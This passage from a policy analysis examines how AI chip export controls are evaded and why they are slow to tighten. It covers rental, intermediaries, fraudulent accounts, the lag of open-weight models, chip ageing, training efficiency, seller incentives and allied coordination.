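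Long chains of intermediaries hide the final buyer, and closing one intermediary leaves the others in business. The relay servers that resell access to Claude are spread over hundreds of networks, so no single hosting company could shut down the trade. In drug control, closing a dominant supplier worked better than regulating thousands of pharmacies. The chip trade has had dominant intermediaries too, including Megaspeed and the company that ordered the Super Micro servers. Megaspeed's size made it easy to find, but although officials began investigating it in 2024, the government did not put it on the Entity List until November 2026.

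Rental sped up avoidance of the chip controls because buyers could start using chips without smuggling them. The limit on rental still came more than four years after the first chip rule, even though faster avoidance should bring new rules sooner. One reason for the delay is that rental was useful to many people besides Chinese laboratories, including the owners of Malaysian data centres and the American companies that sold them chips.

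### New accounts, copies and open models

When users can replace banned accounts cheaply, bans do little to deter them, and the provider soon needs a stricter check. Anthropic has reported that Chinese laboratories used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. Its ban on customers based on who owns them seems to have worked better on large companies that sell products to the public.

Publishing a model has tended to end escalation, even though it allows unlimited copying. Once anyone can download the model, its developer has no controls left to tighten. BIS exempted open-weight models from its 2025 control on weights, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of cyber risk have also excluded them so far.

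The effect of a control on closed models therefore depends on how far open models lag behind them. Epoch AI estimates that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by an average of four months. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. This test favours open models, because they need to come out ahead in only 5 per cent of repeated estimates from resampled benchmark scores. If the open model's central score has to be higher than the leading model's, the lag is six months. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

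The true lag is probably longer than four months, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and companies don't always release their strongest closed models. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it nearly eight months.

In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, compared with six to ten for earlier models. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the strongest American models. Some customers may not need the strongest model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks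 people pay Anthropic for.

These lags are shorter than the 12 months BIS needed for its fastest revision of the chip rules. If officials took that long to write a rule about a particular model's abilities, an open-weight model would probably have the same abilities before the rule took effect. Officials therefore have a reason to send companies letters, which are quicker but have a weak legal basis, and developers have a reason to use their head start to fix the software flaws their models find.

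### Ageing chips

Chips keep working for years, but their share of the world's computing power shrinks quickly. World capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, the share held by a fixed stock of chips falls from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent after one year and 0.09 per cent after two. Nvidia's sales have already shifted to newer chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the B300 makes up most of the computing power Nvidia sells, and The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the older H100 has dropped below a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue.

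Smuggled H100s that officials fail to recover should therefore matter less each year, at least for frontier training. But buyers who want to keep up must find new chips, so the incentive to smuggle returns with each generation. The 130 servers in the Taiwanese case contained B300s. A B300 has 3.4 times the TPP of an H100, so a buyer who replaced H100s one for one would match about one year of world growth in AI computing power. After that, the buyer would need to smuggle more chips as well as better ones.

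A chip's age matters much less for running a finished model. Even under a control on new chips, an H100 produces as many answers per hour from a given model in its fourth year as in its first, and a better model of the same size makes those answers more useful.

Growth in capacity also makes diversion harder to see in world totals. By May 2026 the world had the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The 140,000 diverted chips that CNAS estimated for 2024 would be under 1 per cent of that, even if all were H100s.

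### More efficient training

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, puts gains in algorithmic efficiency at about 400 per cent a year. At that rate, the same result takes a quarter or a fifth of the compute a year later, depending on how one reads the percentage. Epoch's table allows a rough check. GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in early 2023 and scored 126, while DeepSeek's V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ in late 2024 and scored 133. V3 therefore scored higher with less than a sixth of the compute 21 months later, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year.

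As training becomes more efficient, a fixed limit on compute allows more capable models every year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests lowering limits on training whenever a model matches an earlier result with fewer resources. But if officials lowered the limit every year, it would cover more and more ordinary computing. Cold War limits failed because they also came to cover ordinary computers, which had become powerful enough to reach them.

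Efficiency also raises the value of each chip. A company that can train four models with the hardware it once needed for one has more reason to buy chips, and Chinese buyers applied for 3.4 million American chips even after Tencent had shown what it could do with H20s. Buyers who only want to repeat last year's result need fewer chips and so have less reason to smuggle them, but a laboratory racing its competitors will use every chip it can get.

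These gains alone can't explain how Kimi K2.5 caught up with Grok 4. At a fourfold or fivefold gain each year, closing an 86-fold gap in compute would take about three years, but Moonshot took less than seven months. Epoch's figure for Grok may be much too high, xAI may have used its compute inefficiently, or Moonshot may have learned from other companies' models, as Anthropic alleges. An official who attributed the whole gap to efficiency would overestimate how quickly chip limits become obsolete.

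### What sellers know and what they lose

Sellers see orders, payments and service requests long before investigators do, but lose revenue if they act on them. Customers with headquarters in China brought Nvidia $7.9 billion in the quarter to July 2026, about 8 per cent of its revenue, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026). Huang had claimed that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 per cent to zero in 2025. The two figures cover different periods and count different things, but they show that access to the Chinese market was still worth lobbying for. Observer credits Huang with helping to reverse the 2025 chip ban.

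The cases of Toshiba Machine and Applied Materials support the view that commercial interest encourages evasion. But sellers have sometimes acted before the government did. TSMC reported a die it had made to the Commerce Department, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before BIS listed it, and Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies even though it lost sales by doing so.

Chipmakers lose less money by refusing doubtful customers when capacity is scarce. TrendForce says TSMC's 3-nanometre and 5/4-nanometre lines were fully booked in the second quarter of 2026, so TSMC could give a doubtful customer's place to another designer at little cost. That may not last, as Zeng reports that TSMC has raised its monthly targets to 165,000 wafers at 3 nanometres and 125,000 for the advanced packaging that AI chips need. If supply overtakes demand, TSMC will lose a sale each time it refuses an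 order.

### Delays, allies and reversals

The time between discovering a problem and writing a rule has varied more than the technology can explain. TSMC received its order within a month. For rented chips, BIS asked for public comments in October 2023 and adopted a limit 37 months later. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that, in between, BIS warned suppliers to treat model training for Chinese companies as a sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use. Such a warning leaves suppliers to decide how much risk to take.

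Adding countries to a rule also takes longer than rerouting a shipment. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) says BIS saw Chinese entities using third countries during the first year of the chip limits and extended the licence requirement to places such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. Traders then used Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which BIS had left out. C4ADS found restricted chips still passing through Vietnam between 2023 and 2025, so a licence requirement doesn't close a route unless someone enforces it.

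Allied governments can stop a buyer from switching to a foreign supplier, but they may bear much of the cost. China provided 33 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025, and ASML expects about 20 per cent in 2026. *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the Match Act would press allies to adopt American limits on immersion machines and let Washington act alone if they refused. The United States has prepared to act alone. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the American rules of December 2024 presume that every chipmaking machine contains an American chip, which extends US legal reach to almost all of them.

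Allies have also tightened controls before the United States. BIS restricted more tools in October 2023, which Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes as an apparent attempt to match Japanese and Dutch rules. Cooperation can therefore speed up escalation as well as make each control more durable, since each member's new rule gives the others a reason to follow.

Reversing a control slows the tightening of the written rules, but can make the next control harder to enforce. Buyers have reason to wait if they expect a ban to end, and to stockpile if they expect a permission to end. When BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it planned to lift licence requirements for Malaysia, according to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025). BIS imposed new requirements in November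 2026. Malaysian companies had 18 months to import advanced chips without a licence, and the new requirements can't recover any that have since gone to China.
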